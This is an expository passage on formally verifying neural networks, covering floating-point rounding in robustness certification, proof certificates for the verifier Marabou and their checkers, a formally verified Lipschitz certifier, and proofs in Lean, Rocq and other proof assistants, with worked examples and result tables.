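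This limit depends on the sizes of the products but not on the order in which the program adds them. For 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 it allows an error of about 8, so it covers the result 0, which was outside the interval. However, large terms make the limit large even when they cancel exactly.

#### From one layer to the network

For each layer, Murray computes two numbers that are valid for every input in the region. The first, r, is an upper limit on the length of the layer's exact output, when that list of numbers is treated as a vector. The second, D, is an upper limit on the distance between the computed output and the exact one. For a ReLU layer with weights W and biases b, the new values are

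r′ = ‖W‖·r + ‖b‖

D′ = (‖W‖ + κ·‖|W|‖)·D + κ·‖|W|‖·r + u·‖b‖

plus another tiny term. Here ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, |W| is W with every entry made positive, and κ is about (n + 1)·u. The first part of D′ is the error from earlier layers, which the layer can amplify. The rest is new error from the layer's own multiplications and additions. The matrix |W| appears because the limit on rounding error ignores the signs of the products.

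At the input, r is the length of x plus ε, and D is 0 because a deployed network only receives numbers that its format can represent. A similar formula for the last layer turns r and D into a limit E on the error in the margin. The new test is

(computed margin at x) − L·ε − E_x − E_region > 0

The test needs two error terms because it switches between the two networks twice. E_x covers the rounding in the margin the program computed at x, and E_region covers the rounding at any other input the network might receive.

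For the original example network, on the disc of radius 1 around the origin, the numbers are:

1. The hidden layer has ‖W‖ = √2 and ‖|W|‖ = 2. With n = 2, κ is about 3u.
2. At the input r = 1 and D = 0, so after the hidden layer r = √2 and D = 6u.
3. The margin error is at most about 18u on the disc and 3.5u at its center. Together that is about 1.3 × 10^−6.
4. The test computes 3.5 − 2 − 0.0000013, which is clearly positive.

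Suppose we add 2^24 to the first neuron's bias and subtract it through the output layer's bias. The Lipschitz constant is still 2, so the real-arithmetic test gives 1.5 as before. But the term u·‖b‖ alone is now 2^−24 × 2^24 = 1. The two error limits come to about 6.7 each, and the new test fails by a wide margin. This is a false alarm, because with the bias added last, class A still wins everywhere on this disc in float32. The test fails anyway because the method assumes that every rounding error is as large as possible and in the worst direction.

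#### Overflow

The standard model applies only while the results stay within the format's range. The largest float32 number is about 3.4 × 10^38. Anything much beyond it becomes infinity, and subtracting one infinity from another gives NaN.

Before bounding a layer's error, Murray's certifier checks that no product or sum can overflow for any input in the region. Both checks use r + D instead of r, since the layer receives computed values, which can be longer than the exact ones. The overflow check for one layer needs only the error limit from the layer before, so the reasoning isn't circular.

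### What the extra test costs

Subtracting the error terms makes the certifier accept fewer inputs. Murray recovers some of the rejected inputs by also running the network in float64 before deployment. The difference between the float32 and float64 outputs at x, plus the tiny error limit for float64, then replaces part of the worst-case estimate for x. The measured sizes of the hidden layers' outputs also replace the values of r, which tend to grow much too fast from layer to layer.

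The comparison is with GPUPoly, part of the verifier ERAN from ETH Zurich. GPUPoly runs DeepPoly's linear relaxation on a graphics processor and adds an allowance for rounding to each product along the way. The entries show the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly and each method certified:

| Network | Murray's test, real arithmetic | Float32, worst case | Float32, with measurements | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, float32 |
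|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Clothing | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| Small photos | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

Murray's test loses at most about 3 points on four of the five networks when it accounts for float32. On the photos it loses 19 points, or 8 with measurements. The rounding error grows with the length of the input vector, which is about 29 for the photos and 11 for the characters, and the radius it is compared with is also smaller for the photos. Network size doesn't explain the larger loss, since the 62-class character network has the same hidden layers.

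The comparison favors GPUPoly in some ways and Murray's test in others. GPUPoly had to verify only a box inside the ball that Murray's test covers. Its own float32 mode proved almost nothing on four of the networks, so Murray modified it to analyze in float64 with allowances for float32 rounding in the products. That version ignores float32 rounding in the additions, so it isn't a sound float32 verifier and its figures are too generous. On the other hand, all five networks were trained for Lipschitz certification, which helps Murray's test. Murray's test took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while GPUPoly took 92 to 547 on a graphics processor.

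Accounting for rounding did not reduce the number of images either tool could certify in float64, but in float16 neither tool could certify any. The method's error bound is useless once n·u reaches 1, where n is the number of inputs to a layer and u is the unit roundoff. In float16, n·u is 1.5 for the photo network's first layer, which has 3,072 inputs.

Murray assumes IEEE-754 arithmetic with rounding to nearest, and activations such as ReLU that add no rounding, which excludes sigmoid and tanh. The limit holds for any order of additions, though the machine-checked proof covers only one. TensorFlow breaks the assumptions slightly, because its float32 code replaces extremely small results with 0. Murray proves on paper that larger constants cover this. The theory does not cover fused operations or hardware-specific code.

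### Verify the program instead of the formula

Another option is to choose one implementation and verify its source code. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, point out that ONNX doesn't fix the order of arithmetic operations, whereas a C program does. In C, `x1 + x2 + b` adds x1 and x2 first. A tool that reasons correctly about the C version of the example network should therefore find the input (1, 2^−6), or another like it, and report that m ≥ 1 is false.

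Several of these tools translate the program into a logic formula about individual bits, so the formula describes rounding exactly. This lets them find violations that don't exist in real arithmetic. SoftSign, an activation function, computes x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x grows. In float32 it does:

1. At x = 15 the result is exactly 0.9375.
2. Take x = 15.00000286, three floating-point numbers further up. The sum 1 + |x| lies halfway between two float32 numbers, and the tie rounds up.
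3. The divisor is now slightly too large, and the result is 0.93749994.

The problem is scale. Manino and colleagues assembled 912 C programs with known answers, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They gave eight software verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average a tool answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and returned no answer for the rest:

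| Tool | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 |

Most of the incorrect answers were false alarms. PeSCo's ten incorrect answers were worse because they classified unsafe programs as safe. Manino and colleagues also develop ESBMC, but ran it unmodified in the study.

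The share of problems solved fell quickly as the networks got larger. The average tool solved 42% of the problems about single layers with two to ten inputs, 3% of those about small control networks from the annual verification competition, and none about the networks that estimate probability densities. ESBMC solved 16 of 108 problems on one family of networks, and ten of those 16 involved layers of only four neurons.

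Functions such as exp and tanh cause a separate difficulty because the C99 standard leaves their accuracy, and even that of ordinary addition, to each implementation. A verification tool therefore has to make assumptions about it. CBMC often assumed that functions like exp could return almost any value, which produced false alarms. Adding the source code of one specific math library cut CBMC's incorrect answers from 121 to 25, while its correct answers fell only from 371 to 354.

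Progress has been uneven. The 2023 version of ESBMC gave 295 wrong answers on these programs, mostly because of a bug in an unrelated algorithm. The 2024 version gave none. The 2025 version solved 231 programs and gave ten wrong answers. The 2026 version gave no wrong answers but solved only 114 programs.

The conversion to C also gave some indirect evidence about ordinary networks. The existing verifiers had reported 208 violated properties in the competition problems, and Manino and colleagues reproduced all but two of the violations in float32 C code.

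A proof about C code applies to the compiled program only if that program keeps the order of operations in the source and rounds as the verifier assumed. Compilers have settings that break both conditions to make the program faster.

### Put rounding into the constraints

Mixed-integer programming can account for rounding without describing individual bits. FMIPVerify, by Shifu Yang and colleagues, encloses the rounded results in ranges of real numbers, and an optimizer can handle these ranges as ordinary constraints.

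The example network with the bias of 2^24 shows how such an encoding works. When the program adds the bias last, that addition is off by at most 1, and the other rounding errors are negligible. So h1 can be anywhere from x1 + x2 − 1 to x1 + x2 + 1, and the lowest margin that the constraints allow is about 0.5. This bound is nearly exact, because the float32 margin falls to 0.5 at inputs near (1, 0). If the program instead adds x2 to the bias first, two additions can each be off by 1, and the constraints allow a margin of −0.5. The true float32 minimum for that order is 1.5. The bound is lower because the constraints include only the range of each rounding error, not the fact that both roundings go in a harmless direction.

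According to Murray, the published tests of FMIPVerify used images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of those in the table above.

### Fixed-point networks

A fixed-point number is an integer with an implied scale. For example, with six binary digits after the point, the integer counts 64ths. Adding two such numbers is integer addition, which is exact unless the result is too large for the format, so the order of additions makes no difference. A 32-bit format with six digits after the point can hold every number in the opening calculation and gives m = 1.5 in either order.

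Rounding still occurs in multiplication. Multiplying two numbers with π binary digits after the point gives a result with up to 2π digits after the point, and the hardware drops the extra ones. The error is at most 2^−π however large the numbers are. Szász and colleagues name fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative that would allow sound verification of deployed networks, because its rounding error has a known limit.

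The effort then goes into choosing the number formats. Every value needs enough digits before the point to avoid overflow and enough after it to be accurate. The tool Daisy searches for a combination of digit lengths that needs little hardware and keeps the total error below a target. It works best on code without loops or arrays, so a network's layers have to be written out as individual operations first.

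### Treat rounding as a disturbance

When a network controls a machine, the property that matters is usually about the machine, for example that a robot never hits a wall. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) treat the rounding error as a disturbance of limited size when proving such a property.

Their introductory example is a robot that moves along a corridor at distance p from an obstacle. It sets its velocity v toward the obstacle at least once every T seconds. In real arithmetic, the robot is always safe if it chooses any v ≥ 0 with p − T·v ≥ 0. With rounding, this rule fails. When the robot reaches the obstacle, the only permitted velocity is 0, and any error in the wrong direction causes a collision. Braking earlier doesn't help, because small errors can still move the robot forward cycle after cycle.

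The rule has to allow the robot to back away. If the error in the velocity is at most δ, the network f has to satisfy

p − T·(f(p) + e) ≥ 0 for every p ≥ 0 and every e between −δ and δ

With T = 1 second and δ = 1 centimeter per second, a robot that touches the obstacle must back away at 1 centimeter per second or more. An ordinary verifier for real arithmetic can check this condition, since e is one more input. The result covers the robot's whole operation, because the condition ensures that a robot that is safe in one control cycle is also safe in the next.

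Teuber and colleagues describe the general case as a game in which one player chooses control actions and an opponent chooses the disturbances. A control rule is robust if the first player can always keep the system safe. They applied this to an adaptive cruise control and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. One published safety rule for the cruise control was not robust to errors in its output, so they changed it before verifying the network. The aircraft rule had limited robustness without changes.

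Murray starts from a number format and computes the error, whereas Teuber and colleagues start from the error δ the machine can tolerate and look for a format that meets it. They give δ to Daisy, which produces a fixed-point network for a reconfigurable chip. δ can also cover errors in sensors and motors, but every source of error then has to fit within it.

### What each method assumes

| Method | Order of operations | Arithmetic and hardware |
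|---|---|---|
| Intervals that follow the program | One known order | The same format and rounding rules as the program |
| Murray's error limits | Any order of additions | IEEE-754, rounding to nearest, no fused operations |
| GPUPoly as shipped | Any order of additions, according to its developers | IEEE-754, in the format GPUPoly itself uses |
| Verifying C code | The order in the source | A compiler that preserves it, and a known math library |
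| Mixed-integer constraints | The order in the constraints | Rounding errors within the ranges |
| Fixed-point networks | Any order of additions, without overflow | Integer hardware with a known way of dropping digits |
| Rounding as a disturbance | Any order that keeps the error within δ | Anything that keeps the error within δ, and a correct physical model |

There is some reason to doubt the claim for GPUPoly. An earlier CPU version of DeepPoly by the same developers gave false proofs in the hardest test run by Szász and colleagues, who dispute more generally that any existing method is sound when the order of operations varies. Murray assumes the claim is true.

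### Robust networks that depend on rounding

Each of these methods treats rounding as a loss, but in principle rounding does not limit what a provably robust network can compute. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*. For any function on inputs between −1 and 1, some floating-point network computes exactly the function's values rounded to the number format, and interval analysis of that network returns the exact minimum and maximum over every box of inputs. So if a robust classifier exists, some floating-point network makes the same predictions and can be proved robust by interval analysis alone.

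An exact match is possible here because there are finitely many inputs, whereas earlier theorems of this kind for real arithmetic guarantee only arbitrarily close approximation of a continuous function. Hwang and colleagues also modify the interval analysis, rounding both limits to nearest instead of outward. This is sound for the rounded network because rounding never reverses order, so if a ≤ x and c ≤ y, the rounded sum of a and c is at most the rounded sum of x and y.

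The theorem holds even for networks whose activation function returns its input unchanged. In real arithmetic, such a network can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. In float32, adding 2^24 and then subtracting it turns a smooth sum into steps, as in the opening example, so rounding can provide the nonlinearity that normally comes from ReLU.

The theorem proves that such networks exist but doesn't show that training would find one. Hwang and colleagues note that the best provably robust classifiers of small photos had below 63% accuracy, while ordinary ones exceeded 99%. The proof also assumes left-to-right summation, rounding to nearest, and correctly rounded activation functions. A network that relies on rounding errors in this way could compute something quite different on a machine that adds in another order.

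## Check the result with a small trusted program

Bugs, rounding errors and faulty libraries have led verifiers to report false proofs. Proving a whole verifier correct would take too much work, because a mature one is large and complicated. It is much easier to let the verifier search by any method and then check its result with a small separate program.

Checking a counterexample takes one run of the network. A "proved" result means that no counterexample exists, so there is nothing to run, and the verifier has to supply a certificate instead. A certificate is data that a simple program, the checker, can use to confirm the result. If the verifier made a mistake, its certificate should fail the check, so only the checker has to be correct.

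### Multipliers that prove a contradiction

To prove m ≥ 1 on the example network, a verifier has to show that m < 1 is impossible in every case. When both neurons are on, m = 3.5 − 2·x1, so m < 1 means

2·x1 > 2.5

On the square, x1 ≤ 1. Doubling this gives 2·x1 ≤ 2, a contradiction. The certificate for this case is the multiplier 2. A solver may need time to find it, but anyone can check it by doubling one inequality.

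The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers always exist. Suppose a list of linear inequalities, each written as "weighted sum ≤ constant", has no solution. Then each inequality has a multiplier such that:

1. No multiplier is negative.
2. Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results makes all the variables cancel.
3. The constant on the right-hand side of the total is negative.

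The total is then 0 ≤ a negative number. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists these three conditions as all the checker has to test. In the case above, relaxing m < 1 to m ≤ 1 gives −2·x1 ≤ −2.5. Multiplying this by 1 and the other inequality, x1 ≤ 1, by 2, then adding the results, gives 0 ≤ −0.5.

The converse is much easier to prove, because any solution of the list would also satisfy the total, and nothing satisfies 0 ≤ −0.5. A checker relies only on the converse. The harder direction matters for the verifier because it means that every impossible case has a certificate.

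Multipliers can also prove a bound directly. The variable terms must then add up to the expression being bounded instead of cancelling. Here, multiplying x1 ≤ 1 by 2 gives 2·x1 ≤ 2, so m ≥ 1.5 whenever both neurons are on.

### The form that Marabou uses

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, extended the verifier Marabou to produce certificates, which they believed no other neural network verifier did at the time. Marabou describes a network by equations and gives each variable a lower and an upper bound. For the example network, let s1 and s2 be the neurons' sums, B the score of class B, and a1 and a2 the differences between each neuron's output and its sum. The equations are:

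```
x1 + x2 - s1 = 0
x1 - x2 - s2 = 0
h1 - s1 - a1 = 0
h2 - s2 - a2 = 0
h1 + h2 - B  = 0
```

A violation means B ≥ 2.5. When both neurons are on, a1 and a2 are 0. The certificate has one multiplier per equation, and these may be negative. With 1, 1, −1, −1 and 1, the equations add up to

2·x1 + a1 + a2 − B = 0

The checker then computes the largest value the bounds allow for the left side, 2 + 0 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5. Since the left side cannot reach 0, this case contains no violation.

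This form tolerates small errors in the multipliers for the same reason linear relaxation tolerates errors in its weights. If rounding leaves a variable uncancelled, the checker includes that variable's bound in the total. A checker that required exact cancellation would reject such multipliers. The check also needs no division, which makes it less sensitive to rounding.

### A tree of cases

A complete certificate is a tree that follows the verifier's splits, with multipliers at the end of every branch:

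```
whole square, B >= 2.5
  h1 off       h2 <= 2 (lemma)      so B <= 2
  h1 on
    h2 off     x1 <= 1, x2 <= 1     so B = x1 + x2 <= 2
    h2 on      x1 <= 1, twice       so B = 2*x1 <= 2
```

The checker goes through the tree like this:

1. It compares the root with the original network and property.
2. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the on and off cases of a neuron that belongs to the network, and adds their conditions.
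3. It confirms every lemma, meaning any extra fact that the verifier derived along the way.
4. At the end of each branch, it combines the equations and tests whether the largest possible total is negative.

The first step is necessary because a valid proof can be about the wrong problem. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, tested general-purpose logic solvers and found one whose valid proofs refuted a different problem from the one it was given.

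The second step matters because a missing case can hide a counterexample. The claim "m ≥ 2" is false because m = 1.5 at (1, 0). But m is 3.5 when both neurons are off, so a tree with only that case would appear to prove the claim.

Lemmas are necessary because some bounds do not follow from adding equations. In the branch where h1 is off, the equations and the limits on x1 and x2 show that s2 ≤ 2. To conclude that h2 ≤ 2, we also need the fact that a ReLU neuron's output is at most u if its sum is at most u and u is not negative. The certificate includes the name of the rule used, and the checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

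Marabou may tighten bounds many thousands of times in one run, and storing a proof for each step would use far too much memory. For bounds that come from equations, it instead keeps one list of multipliers per bound and updates the list whenever the bound improves. It records separate lemmas only for the ReLU steps.

### How large certificates get

A counterexample is a single input, but a proof that none exists may need a huge tree of case splits. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of a Marabou proof depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Better software probably can't fix this in general, because if every true guarantee had a certificate of polynomial size, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

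In a 2022 study, Isac and colleagues ran Marabou on 180 problems for the ACAS Xu networks, and it reported 113 as proved. The certificates had more than 1.46 million branch ends, and producing them added 5.7% to the running time on average. The checker rejected 77 of the branch ends, from 16 problems. Isac and colleagues passed each rejected case to cvc5, a slower general-purpose solver, which proved each one in under 20 seconds. So Marabou's results were correct for these cases and only the multipliers were wrong, probably because of rounding.

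That experiment ran with several of Marabou's techniques for tightening bounds switched off, because the proof system did not support them yet. Marabou also simplified each problem before it began recording the proof, so the certificates do not justify that step. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) confirms that proofs were still available for only some of Marabou's features two years later.

#### Removing what the proof does not use

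Marabou records lemmas as it finds them, and many turn out to be irrelevant. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes how to remove them in two stages.

The first stage works backwards from the end of each branch. The combined equation uses the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative coefficient. The program finds the lemmas that supplied those bounds, then the lemmas those depended on, and so on. It can delete any lemma this search never reaches.

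The second stage uses the slack in the contradiction to remove lemmas. In the branch where h1 is off, the total is at most 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, which leaves 0.5 of slack. Suppose Marabou had started with the weaker bound h2 ≤ 2.4 and later learned h2 ≤ 2 as a lemma. Without the lemma, the total would be at most −0.1, which is still negative, so the program can drop the lemma. If the starting bound had been h2 ≤ 4, the program would have to keep the lemma. When a branch uses several lemmas, the program drops the ones that contribute least first and stops when dropping another would use up the slack.

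The printed algorithm mistakenly drops a lemma even when the loss exactly equals the slack, which leaves a total of 0 and therefore no contradiction. A checker would reject such a proof, so the error could prevent certification but could not produce a false guarantee.

Each entry below is an average over the problems that all versions of the method solved. Proof size is the number of lists of multipliers.

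| Problem set | Proof size | After both stages | Checking time | After both stages | Change in solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 s | 7.8 s | +10.7% |
| Control systems | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s | +6.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s | +23.9% |
| Sentence classifiers | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s | +1.7% |
| Wine types | 55,343 | 34,852 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s | −1.9% |

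Checking can take longer than solving. On the digit network, which has seven layers of 250 neurons, checking the original proofs took 1,633 seconds, while the whole verification took 1,278 seconds.

The main benefit on ACAS Xu was lower memory use. With a limit of 16 GB, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of 180 problems and proved 82. With the first stage alone, it never ran out of memory and proved 107, though 29 problems hit the five-hour time limit.

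Even so, certificates are practical only for small networks. Isac and colleagues tested the proof-producing version of Marabou on every problem set from the annual competition where it scaled reasonably well, and all the networks in those sets are much smaller than an image classifier like VGG-16. They count only a handful of attempts to make neural network verifiers produce proofs. Verifiers based on linear relaxation would also have to prove that each line bounds its activation function. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a format in which each step that derives a bound produces its own certificate in exact fractions, so that a checker can combine the certificates.

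### Prove the checker correct

Cordeiro and colleagues point out that Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. Its central test is whether a sum is negative, and rounding can change the sign. If the exact sum at the end of some branch were 0 and the computed sum slightly below 0, the checker would accept a case that contains a violation.

Small checkers have bugs too. Philipp found soundness defects in three proof checkers for logic solvers, including the widely used drat-trim. Philipp also built new checkers, using AI agents to write the code and the proofs, and then introduced bugs to test whether verification would detect them. One altered version had its two exit calls swapped, so it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. It still passed verification because the proof covered the checker's decision but not the line that printed it. Philipp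 then extended the proof to cover the final output.

#### The Imandra checker

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a second checker for Marabou's certificates (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, 2025). Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so the code they proved correct is the code that runs. Imandra also computes with exact numbers, so the checker never rounds.

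They proved that if the checker accepts a tree for a query, then no list of real numbers satisfies all of the query's equations, bounds and ReLU conditions. The proof is an induction over the tree:

- **End of a branch.** The checker has found a combination of equations and bounds that is always negative. A solution would make the same combination at least 0, so there is no solution. This is the easy direction of the Farkas lemma.
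- **Split.** Every neuron's sum is either at most 0 or at least 0, so any solution of the query also solves the on case or the off case. If neither case has a solution, the query has none.

The second part was harder to formalize because the proof has to show that the updated bounds of every variable still hold in at least one of the two cases. The Farkas part took almost 200 lines. It restates the lemma in terms of polynomials, which Imandra's automation handles better than matrices.

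They tested the checker on two sets of small networks and left out proofs of 5 MB or more. Both checkers accepted every proof:

| | Vehicle collision prediction | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou's average solving time | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

The Imandra checker took nearly five times as long as Marabou needed to find the proofs, and roughly 8,000 and 900 times as long as the C++ checker. Exact arithmetic explains part of the difference. Another likely cause is that the checker stores its data in lists, which are easy to reason about but slow, especially since most entries are 0.

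The soundness theorem doesn't yet cover the lemmas about ReLU, which larger networks need. Desmartin and colleagues implemented these lemmas in Imandra but had not proved them sound, so they turned them off in Marabou for the tests. The theorem also applies only to a query that is already a list of equations, so the translation from a network file and a specification must still be trusted. Desmartin and colleagues plan to close this gap by connecting the checker to Vehicle. People can also write such checkers inside a proof assistant such as Lean, where an accepted certificate becomes part of a larger proof.

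The query's equations also describe the real-arithmetic network, so these certificates do not cover rounding in the deployed one.

### Prove the certifier itself correct

The program that runs the Lipschitz test is small enough to prove correct, so the test needs no certificate. Tobler, Syeda and Murray proved such a program correct in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), using Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks code against a written specification.

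They had good reason to distrust unverified code. An earlier certifier by Klas Leino and colleagues, which they examined closely, had three faults:

- **Small weights.** It used power iteration, which rescales a vector at every step by dividing by its length. To avoid dividing by 0, the code added 10^−9 to the length, and for very small weights this addition made the norm come out too low. For a layer with a single weight of 10^−5, it computed a norm of about 9.4 × 10^−6.
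- **Ties.** If all the scores were equal, it certified the input at every radius, although a tie is the least robust output possible.
- **Rounding.** For extremely small weights, it computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certified everything.

An attacker can exploit the first fault. Halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next leaves the network's output unchanged, and repeating this makes one layer's weights as small as the attacker likes. Tobler and colleagues did this to an ordinary digit classifier. The old certifier reported that 98.42% of test images were both correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58, but the researchers found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

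#### What they proved

The new certifier works in two stages. It first computes a Lipschitz constant for the margin between each pair of classes, which it does only once per network. Then, for each input, it applies the Lipschitz test to the network's list of scores y and a radius ε. The theorem about the second stage is:

if the test accepts y at radius ε, then for every network N and input x with N(x) = y, and for which the constants are valid, N gives the same class to every input within ε of x

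The certifier doesn't need x as an input, because the constants hold for the whole network. It rejects every tie, because a margin of 0 can't exceed a nonnegative threshold.

A separate theorem guarantees that the constants are valid. The program computes each layer's norm by Gram iteration, using exact fractions. To keep the fractions short, it cuts every entry to 16 decimal places after each step and adds a bound on the resulting error.

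Gram iteration ends with square roots, which are usually irrational. The program needs a fraction that is never below the true root, and it uses a method attributed to Heron of Alexandria. To approximate √x, start with a number r that is at least √x and repeatedly replace it with

(r + x/r)/2

The new value exceeds √x by exactly (r − √x)²/(2r), which is never negative. Starting from 2, the first three steps for √2 are 3/2, 17/12 and 577/408. The last is about 1.4142157, while √2 is about 1.4142136. Stopping early therefore makes the constant too large, which is safe.

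The proof relies on a few facts that Tobler and colleagues stated as axioms instead of proving in Dafny. One is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and two others concern the norms used in Gram iteration. All are standard mathematics, but they are part of the trusted base, along with Dafny.

#### Results on image classifiers

They trained three networks with a method that keeps Lipschitz constants small:

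| | Digits | Clothing | Small photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 1,024 | 1,664 | 1,536 |
| Radius | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| Classified correctly | 98.4% | 89.1% | 57.7% |
| Certified as robust | 95.74% | 83.65% | 46.12% |
| Both | 95.40% | 79.54% | 35.95% |
| Time to compute the constants | 17 minutes | 20 minutes | 19 hours |

Once the constants are computed, certifying an input takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network. The verified certifier came within 0.3 percentage points of the share of inputs certified by Leino's unverified code on all three datasets. It rejected 4.26% of the digit test images. Attacks found counterexamples for more than half of these, so at most 1.72% of all the digit test images could be robust but uncertified.

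The photo result is much weaker. The best unverified Lipschitz certifiers reached 78.1% on the same task at the same radius, but with more advanced architectures. The verified certifier supports only ordinary layers with ReLU and no biases. It cannot certify the example network because the constant 3.5 is a bias. Tobler and colleagues expect biases to be easy to add and convolutional layers to be possible.

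The theorem's larger limitation is that it assumes real arithmetic. It requires y to be the network's exact output, but a running network produces rounded scores. This rounding allowed Murray to find false certificates for this certifier. Murray's replacement computes the norms in float64, which is orders of magnitude faster than using exact fractions. Its theory has a machine-checked proof in Rocq, but the program that runs is a separate, unverified Python implementation.

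## Prove the guarantee inside a proof assistant

The verified certifier for the Lipschitz test outputs yes or no for each image. Anyone who needs that result in a longer proof, such as a proof that a car stays on its road, has to transfer it by hand. In a proof assistant, the guarantee is itself a theorem, so later proofs can use it directly and the kernel checks the whole proof.

For the example network, the proof is short enough to print. It uses Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics:

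```
noncomputable def margin (x1 x2 : ℝ) : ℝ :=
  7/2 - max 0 (x1 + x2) - max 0 (x1 - x2)

theorem margin_ge_one (x1 x2 : ℝ)
    (a : -1 ≤ x1) (b : x1 ≤ 1) (c : -1 ≤ x2) (d : x2 ≤ 1) :
    1 ≤ margin x1 x2 := by
  unfold margin
  rcases max_choice 0 (x1 + x2) with h | h <;>
    rcases max_choice 0 (x1 - x2) with k | k <;>
    linarith
```

The hypotheses `a` to `d` describe the square, and the conclusion is m ≥ 1. The proof has three parts:

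1. `max_choice` proves that a maximum equals one of its two arguments, so each ReLU outputs either 0 or its sum. That makes four cases.
2. In each case m is a linear function. `linarith` looks for multipliers that prove 1 ≤ m from the hypotheses, as in a Farkas certificate.
3. The kernel checks the finished proof, so nobody has to trust `linarith`.

### Prove one theorem for all networks

For larger networks, where listing every case is impractical, people prove a general theorem once and leave the rest to computation:

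1. Define the network as a function in the logic, with its weights as data.
2. State the property as a theorem about that function.
3. Write a procedure that computes bounds, and prove that its bounds are true for every network and region it accepts.
4. Run the procedure on the network at hand.
5. Apply the theorem from step 3 to the result of step 4.

Interval bound propagation can serve as the procedure. On the whole square it gives only m ≥ −0.5, but cutting the range of x2 into four strips is enough to prove m ≥ 1:

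| x2 between | h1 at most | h2 at most | m at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.5 and 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The procedure has to confirm that the strips cover the square, and it can do all of its arithmetic in fractions. The theorem in step 2 is about real numbers, so the proof also needs Mathlib's lemmas that converting a fraction to a real number preserves sums, comparisons and maxima.

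### Which number types can compute

`margin` can't be run, so Lean requires the word `noncomputable` in front of its definition. Mathlib's real numbers are classical, and comparing two of them relies on the axiom `Classical.choice` instead of a procedure. Lean's textbook describes this axiom as "entirely antithetical to a computational interpretation" because it produces an object from only a proof that one exists.

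The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom behind a theorem. According to Lean's manual, a finished theorem should depend on at most three:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when someone merges related objects into one, the merged objects are equal.
- `Classical.choice`.

If the list includes `sorryAx`, somebody left a gap in the proof. The list does not show whether an argument really needed classical logic. Colboubrani (2025), collecting examples on the Lean community's forum, found that even Mathlib's proof that 2 is prime depends on all three axioms.

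Rocq offers more choice. The real numbers in its standard library also rest on axioms, one of which is a form of the limited principle of omniscience, so programs cannot evaluate them either. Proofs about them can use `lra`, a procedure that decides linear inequalities. Konečný and colleagues mention the C-CoRN library, whose real numbers are constructive, as an alternative, but they kept the standard reals partly because many results about them already existed, including a library for interval arithmetic. The Flocq library handles rounding. It defines a floating-point number as a real number that fits a given format, and rounding as a function on the reals. Rocq's kernel can also compute in float64 on the processor, but the proof then relies on the processor's arithmetic being correct.

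Isabelle's logic is classical throughout, but Isabelle can still evaluate a real number whose value is a fraction. *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (Bryant, Woodcock and Foster, 2025) shows Isabelle returning a list of real numbers from −0.25 to 1 in steps of 0.25. This does not work for a number such as e^0.3. In Agda, Murray's library of Bishop's real numbers can compute, but slowly. Agda's built-in float64 type is fast but has hardly any proved properties.

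| Number type | Can a program evaluate it? | Axioms behind a theorem about it |
|---|---|---|
| Lean, Mathlib's reals | No | The three standard ones |
| Lean, fractions | Yes, exactly | At most the same three |
| Lean, `Float` and `Float32` | Only in compiled code | One more for each computed result |
| Rocq, standard reals | No | Axioms for the reals |
| Rocq, C-CoRN's reals | Yes, to any accuracy | None for the reals |
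| Isabelle, reals | Only if the value is a fraction | Isabelle's classical logic, behind every theorem |
| Agda, Bishop's reals | Yes, to any accuracy | None for the reals |

### Kernel, compiled code or certificate

Someone has to carry out the computation in step 4, and the trusted base depends on who does it.

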